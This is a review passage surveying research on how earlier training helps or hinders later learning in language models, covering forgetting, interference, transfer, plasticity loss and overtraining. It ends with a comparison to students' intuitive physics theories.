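Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with a larger version of the two-item calculation. In their account, learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between the two places. They predict that forgetting increases with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact, and decreases as the old answer's lead over other answers grows.

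The account correctly predicts the order of the four conditions, but it doesn't fit the larger experiment if we use the measured cosines directly. A million random identifiers would have at least twenty times as much accumulated overlap as 10,000 name-like places, yet they did less damage. Perhaps all the representations share a large component that has little to do with any particular place, so the overlap that matters is smaller than the measured cosine. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative and use it only to predict orderings.

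They also found a way to reduce the damage. After one epoch of training on known facts, they saved a copy of the model and penalised later versions when their output probabilities differed from the copy's. Accuracy on known facts then fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty. Penalising changes to the weights was much less effective.

The same problem occurs in ordinary instruction tuning. When the researchers tuned the model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, its accuracy on a separate set of facts ended 7.4 points below the best result from any of their training methods. The gap was 1.7 points with the penalty and 0.9 points when they updated only the attention layers. New facts in the tuning data may therefore cause some of the loss of factual recall in instruction tuning. Kaplan and colleagues note that the lost facts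 may still be in the network but harder to retrieve, which would be suppression.

### Similar concepts compete

In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, new learning damaged old knowledge. Overlap with old knowledge can also make new material harder to learn. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) took about a thousand concepts, such as "dog", from a database of everyday knowledge and gave them invented names. The models had to learn from differently worded sentences what each concept was, what it could do, where it was found, and so on.

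The researchers trained models on each target concept together with 100 others that were either the most similar to it, moderately similar or the least similar. The table shows the average probability that the trained models gave to the correct completion of sentences about the target:

| Model | Most similar | Moderately similar | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.575 | 0.672 | 0.759 |
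| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.881 |

All four models did worst when they learned the target concept alongside its most similar concepts. The effect remained among concepts with no words in common. Similar concepts also shared more of the connections inside GPT-2 that mattered most for each concept.

With groups of 100, Llama 3.1 8B's scores were almost equal across conditions, at 0.851, 0.858 and 0.867, because the task was too easy for it. Yao and colleagues then used groups of 20, repeating the examples to keep the amount of training the same, and the scores in the table appear to come from this version. The gap between the conditions was largest in the middle of training and narrowed as the scores approached their ceiling. The researchers conclude that, in the larger model, similar concepts slow learning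 more than they limit its final level. But the final scores still differed by about 11 points, so longer training would be needed to show whether the gap closes.

Learning may be slower because two similar concepts can fit many of the same sentences, but the language model has to complete them differently for each concept, and only an arbitrary name identifies the concept. This resembles the case in the two-item model where the vectors overlap and the targets differ.

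However, every model learned the target concept alongside other concepts. The experiment shows that learning it with similar concepts is worse than learning it with dissimilar ones, but it doesn't show whether either is worse than learning it alone. The models also learned all the invented concepts at the same time, so the results don't show how a concept established in pretraining affects learning a similar new one.

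### When related knowledge transfers

Learning one task can make a similar task quicker to learn. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025), people and neural networks learned a rule-based task, then a second one, and then returned to the original. When the tasks were more similar, the original helped more with learning the second, but learning the second also interfered more with the original. The networks reused their representations of the original task, which made the second quicker to learn but overwrote part of what they had learned first.

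Similarity between tasks can help or hinder learning. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports that networks learned faster when two tasks used identical dimensions and had similar structures, but suffered interference when the dimensions were similar but not identical. Overlap seems to help most when the old solution needs little change.

Yao and colleagues tested transfer between kinds of knowledge. They first trained a model on one kind, such as the properties and uses of their invented concepts, and then on another, such as which categories the concepts belong to. A comparison model spent the same number of initial steps on invented biographies. They compared the average logits of the correct completions:

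transfer = (logit after related training − logit after biographies) / |logit after biographies|

A positive result means the related training helped. Learning about categories raised the result for synonyms and antonyms by 63.74%. Learning about properties and uses helped considerably with both categories and synonyms, but learning about either of those helped much less with properties and uses. Learning most of the other kinds of knowledge helped relatively little with parts and wholes.

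The percentages are hard to interpret as gains in knowledge. If training raises the logits of all possible answers by the same amount, their probabilities don't change, but this measure still counts the increase as transfer. The related training, unlike the biographies, may also have familiarised the model with the invented names. It would be better to compare against a model first trained on unrelated sentences that contain the same names, and to measure how many steps each model needs to reach a given accuracy.

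### Partial knowledge gives a head start

There is more direct evidence that earlier knowledge can speed up learning of the same fact. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the catalogue codes of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Before the training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code if at least one answer was correct.

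The model learned the codes it had latent knowledge of after an average of 2.9 epochs, compared with 11.4 for the others. By the end of 20 epochs, it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. Part of this difference could come from how common the terms and codes are. After adjusting for three measures of frequency, the researchers found that a code not yet learned was still about 2.7 times as likely to be learned in a given epoch if the model had latent knowledge of it.

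A higher starting probability explains some of this advantage. Suppose the correct code starts at a probability of 2% in one case and 1 in 18,961 in the other, the chance of picking it at random from all the codes in the catalogue. In the toy model of supervised tuning, reaching 50% takes 2.2 times as long from the lower starting point, while the observed ratio was 3.9. The toy model omits many details, including that a code consists of several tokens, so the remaining difference isn't necessarily due to another mechanism.

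The researchers also trained the model on 400 codes from a different catalogue and tested it on 379 others that it initially got wrong. It answered 22 of these correctly at some point, and it already had latent knowledge of almost all of those 22. Practice with some codes seems to have made others easier to retrieve. Because the training added nothing about those particular codes, this is evidence that knowledge from pretraining can survive without showing in the model's usual answers.

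Latent knowledge did not clearly protect facts from later damage. Of the 43 codes in this catalogue that the original model knew, it got 24 wrong at least once during training. Codes included in the training data were much less likely to be damaged than those left out. But with only 43 codes, the estimated effect of latent knowledge was too uncertain to rule out either strong protection or strong harm.

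All of this concerns facts that the model already partly knew. It doesn't show that knowing an everyday concept helps a model learn a different, formal one faster. The codes are also arbitrary, so a model can't work them out from what it knows about medicine.

### Early patterns can block useful training signals

Fine-tuning can damage what a model already knows before the model learns much that is new. *How do language models learn facts?* trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned them on biographies of different invented people. Within the first few hundred steps, the models' performance on the original people collapsed, while they learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people.

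None of the new facts contradicted an old one. But after the original training, the models gave confident wrong answers about people they had never encountered, and needed many training steps to correct this overconfidence. Fine-tuning on only some of the original people did not damage knowledge of the rest, so the damage came from the new material, not just from training on a narrower set of examples.

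The models' attention patterns, which determine which earlier words influence a prediction, stayed stable during the collapse. The researchers also reproduced the main effects in a simple network without attention. They conclude that new facts mostly corrupted associations stored in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. This conclusion fits Kaplan and colleagues' account of overlapping facts.

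Mixing the old biographies into the new training data, known as replay, helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial collapse. Replay also helped when Yao and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large recent facts about the world and then trained it on biographies of invented people. The model answered 60.9% of questions about the recent facts correctly when the new training data included a random tenth of the earlier material, and 1.9% when it included none.

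Another experiment in *How do language models learn facts?* comes closer to showing that a statistical shortcut hinders later learning. Models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was across all the biographies. Their performance then plateaued before they learned which facts belonged to which person.

The researchers saved one model's attention patterns at different points in training, then trained new models from scratch with these patterns in place of their own. Models given patterns from after the flat period started learning individual facts without a delay. Those given patterns from step 500 or 1,000 learned more slowly than those given patterns from before training.

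Early in training, a model mostly attends to the words that indicate what kind of fact comes next, such as "is a native of", and largely ignores the person's name. This is enough for it to predict common birthplaces. But when it gets a particular person's birthplace wrong, little of the training signal reaches the representation of the name, where it would be most useful. The shortcut therefore makes it harder for the model to learn the more specific rule that would replace it, which is to predict the birthplace from the name.

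This hindrance occurred within a single stage of training, and the original model overcame it by changing its attention. The borrowed patterns could not adapt to the new model, which probably exaggerated the delay. Even so, the experiment shows that a heuristic can slow learning other than by giving the right answer a low starting probability.

### Learning when an exception applies

Many formal concepts replace an everyday rule only in some cases, so a learner has to keep using the old rule in the others. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* tested a simple form of this problem, in which a model had to accept a false premise for one question without forgetting everything else it knew.

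The correct answer to "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" is "Italy". To produce it, a model has to override the real location of Paris but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If the premise were instead that New York is in Canada, it would be irrelevant, and the correct answer would be "France".

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples helped it with premises that added information, but only slightly with premises that contradicted what it had learned. OpenAI had already trained the model to be factual, which might have made it less likely to accept false premises. To rule this out, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on a randomly generated graph.

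Each node in the graph stood for an entity, such as the Eiffel Tower, and each link for a relation, such as "is in". The models learned all the individual links and some facts that required combining two of them. Training continued for many epochs, until they could also answer two-step questions they hadn't seen. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions with a changed link in the prompt. These questions came in equal numbers from three groups:

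- The premise changed the link from the starting entity, so the model had to use the new link and then recall the next one.
- The premise changed the last link, as in the Eiffel Tower question, so the model had to recall the first link and then use the new one.
- The premise was irrelevant, so the model had to recall both links.

The models quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This is always the right answer when the premise changes the last link, but it fails on the other questions. The models learned to use information from the prompt but not to judge when it was relevant, and they never did well on questions with an irrelevant premise, although these made up a third of the training data.

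As a control, the researchers fine-tuned models of the same kind to write out both steps of an ordinary two-step question. This required a new format but no changes to any facts, and the models quickly reached 100% accuracy. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't destroy the stored links or prevent a model from learning a new task.

But besides removing the conflict, this control removes the premise and the need to choose between the prompt and the model's memory. A closer control would add a link where the graph had none, and mix questions that depend on that link with questions that don't. If the models also failed on this control, their difficulty would be with selecting information rather than with contradicting what they had learned.

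If a pretrained belief resisted change, the model should answer from memory when it ought to accept the premise. The small transformers made the opposite error, relying on the premise when they should have used their memory. GPT-4o's errors were more like those resistance would produce, and the researchers attribute the difference to its training for factuality.

Other transformers were pretrained on both the ordinary facts and the questions with changed links. Their accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest group of questions. They learned faster if a special token marked the questions with changed links. The network can therefore represent the rule, but learns it more easily alongside the facts than afterwards. The researchers warn that adding such questions to pretraining can harm performance on ordinary factual questions.

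*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related problem when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate students with particular misconceptions. When the training data contained only mistakes, the model got worse even at problems where the misconception shouldn't apply. Adding correctly solved examples fixed this, but the graph experiment suggests that examples of when not to use a rule aren't always enough.

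### A familiar rule that stops working

The models discussed so far learned from written answers. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning in a text game where they controlled exactly how strongly pretraining favoured the familiar rule.

In the game, a key normally opens a locked chest, but fails 20% of the time by chance. Sometimes the rule has changed, so that the key never works and a hammer does. If the rule changes in a share ν of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures with the key is

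π(k) = ν/(ν + (1 − ν)0.2ᵏ)

When ν is 5%, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is better once it exceeds about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

The researchers pretrained small transformers on nine million games by a player that switched with probability π(k). The models learned to do almost the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning then lowered the first figure to 10% and raised the second to 77%, so the models used the key more often when it was the better choice and less often when it wasn't. A strong preference for the key in pretraining therefore didn't simply make them more likely to keep using it.

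The result was different when the pretraining games rarely showed a timely switch. When the hammer appeared in one in 23 decisions after two failures, nine out of ten runs learned to switch, provided the model made only a few attempts at each problem. When it appeared in at most one in 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Instead, reinforcement learning reduced the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

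The toy model of reinforcement learning predicts a long delay when the right answer is rare, and these runs show that the effect can be sharp. A group of attempts at a problem teaches the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was 50% when the expected number of such groups was about 35, and 90% when it was about 80. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the models four or eight times as much training, 15 out of 20 runs learned a switch that had seemed impossible to learn.

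Learning also transferred between rules. The game had nine rules of this kind, and in most runs the model learned to switch tools either for all nine or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one rule during training, but its probability of switching for that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned to try another tool whenever the usual one kept failing.

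This experiment comes closest to testing a familiar rule against a less familiar one. Its results fit the view that the hindrance comes from the low starting probability of the right action. But it has no control in which the new rule is equally rare and conflicts with no existing rule, so it doesn't show whether replacing an established rule is harder than learning an equally improbable one where none existed.

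### Everyday and formal concepts

The everyday and Newtonian ideas of motion are an example of related concepts. In everyday life, a moving object seems to need a continuing push, whereas in Newtonian physics it keeps moving unless a force changes its motion. A language model that started with the everyday idea might struggle to learn the formal one, but models are trained on textbooks as well as stories, so their default may already be Newtonian.

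Two studies support the possibility that patterns learned in pretraining hinder learning related concepts. In *AI and the FCI* (2023), ChatGPT struggled to answer a physics concept test as someone who had never learned Newton's laws would. The GPT-4 version avoided naming the laws but often claimed that the Newtonian answer was intuitive. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked three models to reason in a world with Aristotelian physics, with five trials each. Only six of the 15 trials succeeded (four by GPT, two by Claude and none by Gemini), and the failures came from Newtonian ideas that didn't apply in that world.

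Models can default to the formal rule in programming too. They did worse in Wu and colleagues' altered Python, which counts from one as people ordinarily do, than in real Python, which counts from zero. Researchers therefore need to check which idea a model favours, and in what kind of text, before testing whether everyday ideas hinder formal ones.

Training on related tasks may also do little to help or hinder a model. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used simple physical tasks to train models that process images and text. The models improved at the tasks they were trained on but didn't reliably do better on related ones, even when the same physical principles applied.

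We found no study that trains a language model to replace an everyday concept with a formal one and includes a matched control. We found none on replacing everyday physics with Newtonian physics, or familiar arithmetic with altered arithmetic. A fuller search of work on probability and programming might find one.

Such a study could pretrain three small models on the same text, except for passages about objects in an invented world. In the first model's passages, the objects stop as soon as nobody pushes them. In the second's, they keep moving unless something stops them. The third model would read the same number of passages, but about the objects' colours and not their motion. After identical instruction tuning, all three would learn a formal law of motion from the same varied examples.

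If the model with the everyday rule needed more steps than the model that had read about colours, its earlier learning would have hindered it. If the model that had read about continuing motion needed fewer steps than the colours model, its earlier learning would have transferred. A low starting probability for the correct answers would by itself delay learning, so researchers would also have to measure that probability in each model before it learned the law. They could then compare the delay with the one for an unrelated fact that started at the same probability.

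The final test should include both objects that stop because of friction and objects that keep moving without it, because a model that had only learned to reverse its old answers would get the objects with friction wrong. Rewording the questions would show whether the everyday rule returned, and asking about other properties of the objects would show whether learning the law had damaged anything else.

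## How the length and order of earlier training affect later learning

Long training may reduce a model's plasticity, making it slower to learn anything new. A model might therefore be slow to learn a formal law of motion even if no earlier shortcut is interfering. Only interference from a particular pattern would show that early shortcuts obstruct related concepts, and an experiment without a control can't distinguish it from a general loss of plasticity.

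### A control for general decline

To tell the two apart, researchers could take an early and a late checkpoint from one pretraining run and teach each about both invented metals: Zorvathine, which melts when cooled, and its control, which melts when heated.

Suppose the early checkpoint needs 100 steps to learn the heating fact and 130 to learn the cooling fact. If the late checkpoint needs 120 and 156, it takes 20% more steps to learn each fact, but the contradiction still adds 30% to the steps needed. If it needs 100 and 170, its general ability to learn is intact, but the old pattern interferes more with learning the cooling fact.

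Longer pretraining may also make the model more certain that metals melt when heated. The cooling fact would then take longer to learn just because it started at a lower probability, so the researchers would have to measure the starting probabilities. They would also have to tune the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, since a rate that suits an early checkpoint may be wrong for a late one.

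We found no study of long pretraining that compares contradictory material with matched neutral material in this way. Existing studies mostly measure general learning and forgetting.

### Better base models that tune worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tuned the published checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on Anthropic-HH, a collection of assistant conversations. They used the learning rate that worked best for each checkpoint.

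Longer pretraining kept improving the base model but eventually made the tuned model worse. After tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower than the one with 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on general tests such as ARC, a set of school science questions. Its results were no better than those of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this decline "catastrophic overtraining", although it was small.

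Longer pretraining lowered scores after tuning only under some conditions. In OLMo-1B, the decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens with each of two instruction datasets. When the researchers tuned the model to answer questions about images, longer pretraining did not lower its scores on the image task, although some of its scores on text fell. A seven-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

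AlpacaEval measures how well the model learned what the tuning was meant to teach, while ARC measures how much it kept of what it already knew. Only AlpacaEval can show whether earlier training hindered new learning, and most of the evidence is about retention. Springer and colleagues also pretrained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, then tuned them on other material. In a 30-million-parameter model, using the best learning rate for each case, very long pretraining eventually worsened results on the new task for two of six datasets and prediction of the original web text for four.

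### Growing sensitivity

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call progressive sensitivity, meaning that a change of a given size damages a model more the longer it has been pretrained. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of their small models, predictions worsened more in those with longer pretraining. Random noise contains no new pattern that could conflict with an old one, so such a conflict cannot be the cause of this extra damage.

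Their mathematical analysis uses a network of two linear layers that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. But the feature also gives noise something to act on. Each layer carries it with a strength of √σ, which amplifies the noise in the other layer. If each layer is d units wide and the noise in each weight has variance γ², the feature adds dγ²σ to the expected loss for each of the two layers. Learning it therefore changes the loss of the noisy network by

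2dγ²σ − σ² = σ(2dγ² − σ)

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy network's loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Late in pretraining, only weak features remain to be learned, so further training still improves the network without noise but makes the noisy one worse. With more noise, this decline starts earlier in pretraining.

Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task. Penalizing changes to the pretrained weights delays the decline, but the network learns the new task less well. A model can therefore seem hard to fine-tune because its trainers have to use small updates to protect its existing abilities.

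### Length or learning rate?

The later OLMo-1B checkpoints had trained at lower learning rates as well as for longer, because all the checkpoints come from a single run in which the developers gradually lowered the rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decay makes the model fragile by moving it into sharper regions of the loss.

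Sharpness is the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. In a direction with curvature κ, a step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηκ. If κ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. A rate of 0.01 keeps training out of regions with curvature above 200, while a rate of 0.001 allows curvature up to 2,000. Moving a distance δ from the minimum raises the loss by κδ²/2, so the same tuning update could raise the loss ten times as much at a curvature of 2,000 as at 200. Rofin and colleagues caution that nobody has proved that language models behave this way, since they train on noisy gradients with optimisers that adapt to curvature.

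They also tuned four models of about one billion parameters at different learning rates and compared them at the same tuning loss. The models tuned at higher rates lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations moved further from those of the base model. How much a model forgets therefore depends on the learning rate as well as on what it learns.

Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as learning new features and forgetting old ones more readily, which is almost the opposite of a loss of plasticity. This description fits the greater forgetting that Springer and colleagues measured, but it doesn't easily explain the lower AlpacaEval scores.

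In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the learning rate more directly by holding the length of pretraining constant. They pretrained models with one and eight billion parameters, either lowering the learning rate or keeping it constant after a short warm-up, then searched for the best learning rate for tuning each model. Before tuning, the larger model with a constant rate scored 0.8 points below the best model with decay. After tuning, it scored 1.1 points above the best model with decay. The smaller model went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 ahead, which could be chance. So one model can score higher than another before tuning and lower after it, even when both had the same length of pretraining.

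Learning-rate decay may not be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run of their small models, and sensitivity still grew with training length. But a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so these runs don't fully separate the effect of decay from that of length.

The decline also depends on how the model is switched from pretraining to instruction tuning. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used the same OLMo-1B checkpoints but moved gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss. Both this method and mixing pretraining text into the data throughout tuning reduced the decline while keeping strong results on the tuning task. Since a less abrupt change can prevent some of the damage, long pretraining does not determine the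 outcome by itself.

Long pretraining may also make tuning less predictable. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make OLMo and a family of BERT models less stable, so that small disturbances during tuning lead to solutions that are further apart. This finding concerns how closely repeated runs agree, and runs that disagree can still learn the task equally well.

### Learning Vietnamese after eight other languages

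More than two decades ago, researchers noticed that trained networks can lose the ability to learn. Later work on warm starts found that a network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it can do worse on new examples than one trained on all of it from the beginning. Studies of continual learning, in which a network is trained on a long series of tasks, found a similar decline, which came sooner in smaller networks. Most of this work used small networks, images or reinforcement learning, so it was unclear how much applied to language models.

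Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, used ordinary text to test how the length of earlier training affects later learning. They trained transformers on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion fresh tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy. They measured the area under the Vietnamese loss curve, which is smaller when the model learns faster or starts with a lower loss.

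They chose Vietnamese because it is unrelated to the other eight languages, which makes it a reasonable equivalent of the neutral material in the control. It isn't perfectly neutral, since a model's knowledge of other languages can still help.

At first, more training helped the larger models. The area fell by more than 1.5% in the largest, which had 314 million parameters outside its embeddings (the table of vectors for tokens). Eventually the area began to rise in every model. The rise started right after the first cycle in the models with 5 and 12 million parameters, but only after the seventh in one with 83 million. The researchers reset the optimiser for each language and kept the learning rate constant after each warm-up, so neither outdated optimiser settings nor learning rate decay explains the rise.

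However, they did not search for a new learning rate at each checkpoint. With a higher rate, a late checkpoint might have learned Vietnamese as quickly as an earlier one.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters became slower to learn Vietnamese even without abrupt changes of language, when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. After 475 billion tokens of the mixture, the 27-million-parameter model did worse than on its first test. When the languages came in turn, this happened after 320 billion tokens. The first test appears to have come earlier in the mixed run, so the difference may not mean that mixing the languages slowed the decline. Nobody has tested the larger models in the series on such a mixture.

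The most recent language also affected how well models learned the next one. They learned Vietnamese better just after English and worse just after Japanese, and these differences often hid the smaller effect of plasticity loss. Lu and colleagues likewise found that safety text protected models more when it came at the end of pretraining than when it came slightly earlier. In a critical period, by contrast, early experience has effects that later experience can't easily undo.

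### No single internal cause

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for changes inside the networks that might explain the decline, including changes in the average size of the weights. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, can make an update of fixed size have less effect when the weights are large. The weights tended to grow, but the timing did not match the decline. In the 53-million-parameter model, they grew while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese, and in the 106-million-parameter model, they shrank for twelve cycles after the decline had begun.

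Another possible explanation for the loss of plasticity was inactive units, those whose average activation was at most 1% of their layer's average. They grew to over 95% of one layer in the 53-million-parameter model and almost 80% of one layer in the 106-million-parameter model. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity than both, even though its share of inactive units stopped growing after the fifth cycle.

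Some attention heads collapsed, concentrating on very few tokens, while others spread their attention almost evenly. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one. Each of these changes could reduce a network's usable capacity, but none of them reliably predicts when the decline starts. Reviving inactive units or limiting weight growth during training would better test whether these changes cause the decline.

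### When more pretraining helps

Over a shorter range of pretraining lengths, more pretraining improves later learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human chess games, tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

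Models that predicted human moves better also solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the amount of reinforcement learning allowed. Models pretrained on more tokens also tended to improve faster. The correlation between the logarithm of the token count and the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning was 0.84.

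Longer pretraining could have produced the steeper curves just by giving the models a higher starting success rate. In the idealised version of GRPO, the training method used, the success rate p rises at a speed proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5, so a model that starts at 30% improves about 3.6 times as fast as one that starts at 10%, even if nothing else differs between them. The benefit of a better start is still transfer, but it isn't evidence of greater plasticity, meaning a greater ability to learn.

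Another result in the study comes closer to showing that a particular pattern can hinder later learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model had preferred from the start. For this result, Shen and colleagues compared puzzles of different difficulty, so it doesn't show whether longer pretraining makes such wrong preferences harder to overcome.

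They found the same overall pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. When OLMo-1B's decline began, it had trained on more than twelve times as much text as the longest of these runs, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Second Run*, followed a much longer run. Their model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token, and they pretrained it on 11.8 trillion tokens. They gave checkpoints a short round of supervised tuning and compared the results:

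| Pretraining interval | Base scores | Score after tuning, start | Score after tuning, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7 trillion tokens | Nearly flat | 65.34 | 66.83 |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion tokens | Nearly flat | 70.54 | 72.93 |

The two rows can't be compared because the checkpoints in the first received two passes through the tuning data and those in the second only one. Within each row, though, the tuned model improved while the base model seemed to have stopped improving, the reverse of what happened to OLMo-1B. The learning rate was constant in both intervals, which fits the view that learning-rate decay causes some of the damage. But this model is also much larger than OLMo-1B and was trained on different data, which could also explain the difference.

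The scores after tuning measure how well each checkpoint performs, not how quickly it learned, and the base scores come from different tests. The gains could therefore come from knowledge that the base tests missed, with no change in how readily the model learns. Cai and colleagues tuned each checkpoint only once, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints could be due to chance.

Cai and colleagues measure learning speed as the gain in score for each tenfold increase in tuning data, which they call learning aptitude. On BFCL, a test of using software tools, their model started at 31.32 and Qwen3-30B-A3B at 40.04, but their model gained 8.62 points per tenfold increase, against 3.33 for Qwen3, and finished ahead. The faster gain may be transfer from related material, because their pretraining data included many examples of software agents at work. They used the measure to compare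 different models and left comparing checkpoints of one run to future work. Applying it to early and late checkpoints would test directly whether long pretraining had changed the speed of learning.

### Are practical models trained for that long?

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the point at which each of their models began to learn Vietnamese less well:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

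where P is the number of parameters outside the embeddings and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the parameters delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives these predictions:

| Parameters | Predicted onset, in tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 314 million | 0.7 trillion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
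| 70 billion | 60 trillion | 860 |

Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments. The formula is based on eight model sizes, two of which fit it poorly, so the last row is little more than a guess. The prediction for one billion parameters is fairly close to the 2.5 trillion tokens at which OLMo-1B declined, and the prediction for seven billion is consistent with the lack of a decline at 3 trillion. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured how well models learned a new language, while Springer and colleagues measured instruction following and forgetting.

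A common rule for making the best use of computing power is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, far below any figure in the table. Developers often go well beyond this because a small model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run than a larger one. Llama-3-8B received 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, which is past the predicted onset. OLMo-1B received 3,000 per parameter.

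A model can still learn well after passing the onset, because the decline starts from its best performance. The formula gives an onset of about 90 billion tokens for the 27-million-parameter model, but until 320 billion tokens the model was still at least as good at learning Vietnamese as it had been after one cycle. If the same ratio held, a seven-billion-parameter model would have to train on more than 30 trillion tokens before the extra pretraining did more harm than good for learning a new language.

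The decline is therefore most likely to matter in small models with very long pretraining, and even OLMo-1B lost only a few percent. Larger models probably stop training well before that point, although the makers of most commercial models don't publish the figures needed to check. So when a large model has trouble learning material that contradicts its pretraining, a general loss of plasticity is unlikely to be the main reason, but only a comparison with how well it learns neutral material could rule that out in a particular case.

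## Human intuitions after schooling, and how far the comparison holds

Children come to physics lessons with their own ideas about motion, just as they have their own ideas about what is alive and what air is. Psychologists call these ideas intuitive theories because children use them much as scientists use theories, to explain what has happened and predict what will happen next. For example, many young children think of air as empty space, so they deny that it has weight, takes up room or consists of atoms.

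Learning that air is matter changes what a child means by matter, whereas learning the name of an unfamiliar animal only adds to what the child already believes. Psychologists call the first kind of learning conceptual change, and they disagree about what happens to the intuitive theory afterwards. On the replacement account, the child restructures the intuitive theory into the scientific one, so the old theory no longer exists separately. On the coexistence account, both theories remain, and even an educated adult has to favour the scientific one whenever they conflict. The corresponding outcomes for a language model would be that instruction tuning erases a pretrained pattern or only suppresses it.

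### Slower and less accurate

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, reasoned that a surviving intuitive theory should slow people down where it contradicts science. They asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements about ten subjects as true or false, quickly but carefully. For half the statements, intuition and science give the same verdict, as with "The moon revolves around the Earth". For the other half they give opposite verdicts, as with "The sun revolves around the Earth". These are the results for six of the subjects:

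| Subject | Correct, same verdict | Correct, opposite verdicts | Extra time, opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 600 ms |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 518 ms |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 102 ms |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 243 ms |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 172 ms |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 151 ms |

Students were less accurate and slower in all ten subjects when intuition and science disagreed, although the delay was not statistically significant for inheritance or mechanics. The journal article that followed, *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), covered 150 students, according to Scientific American, and found the same pattern.

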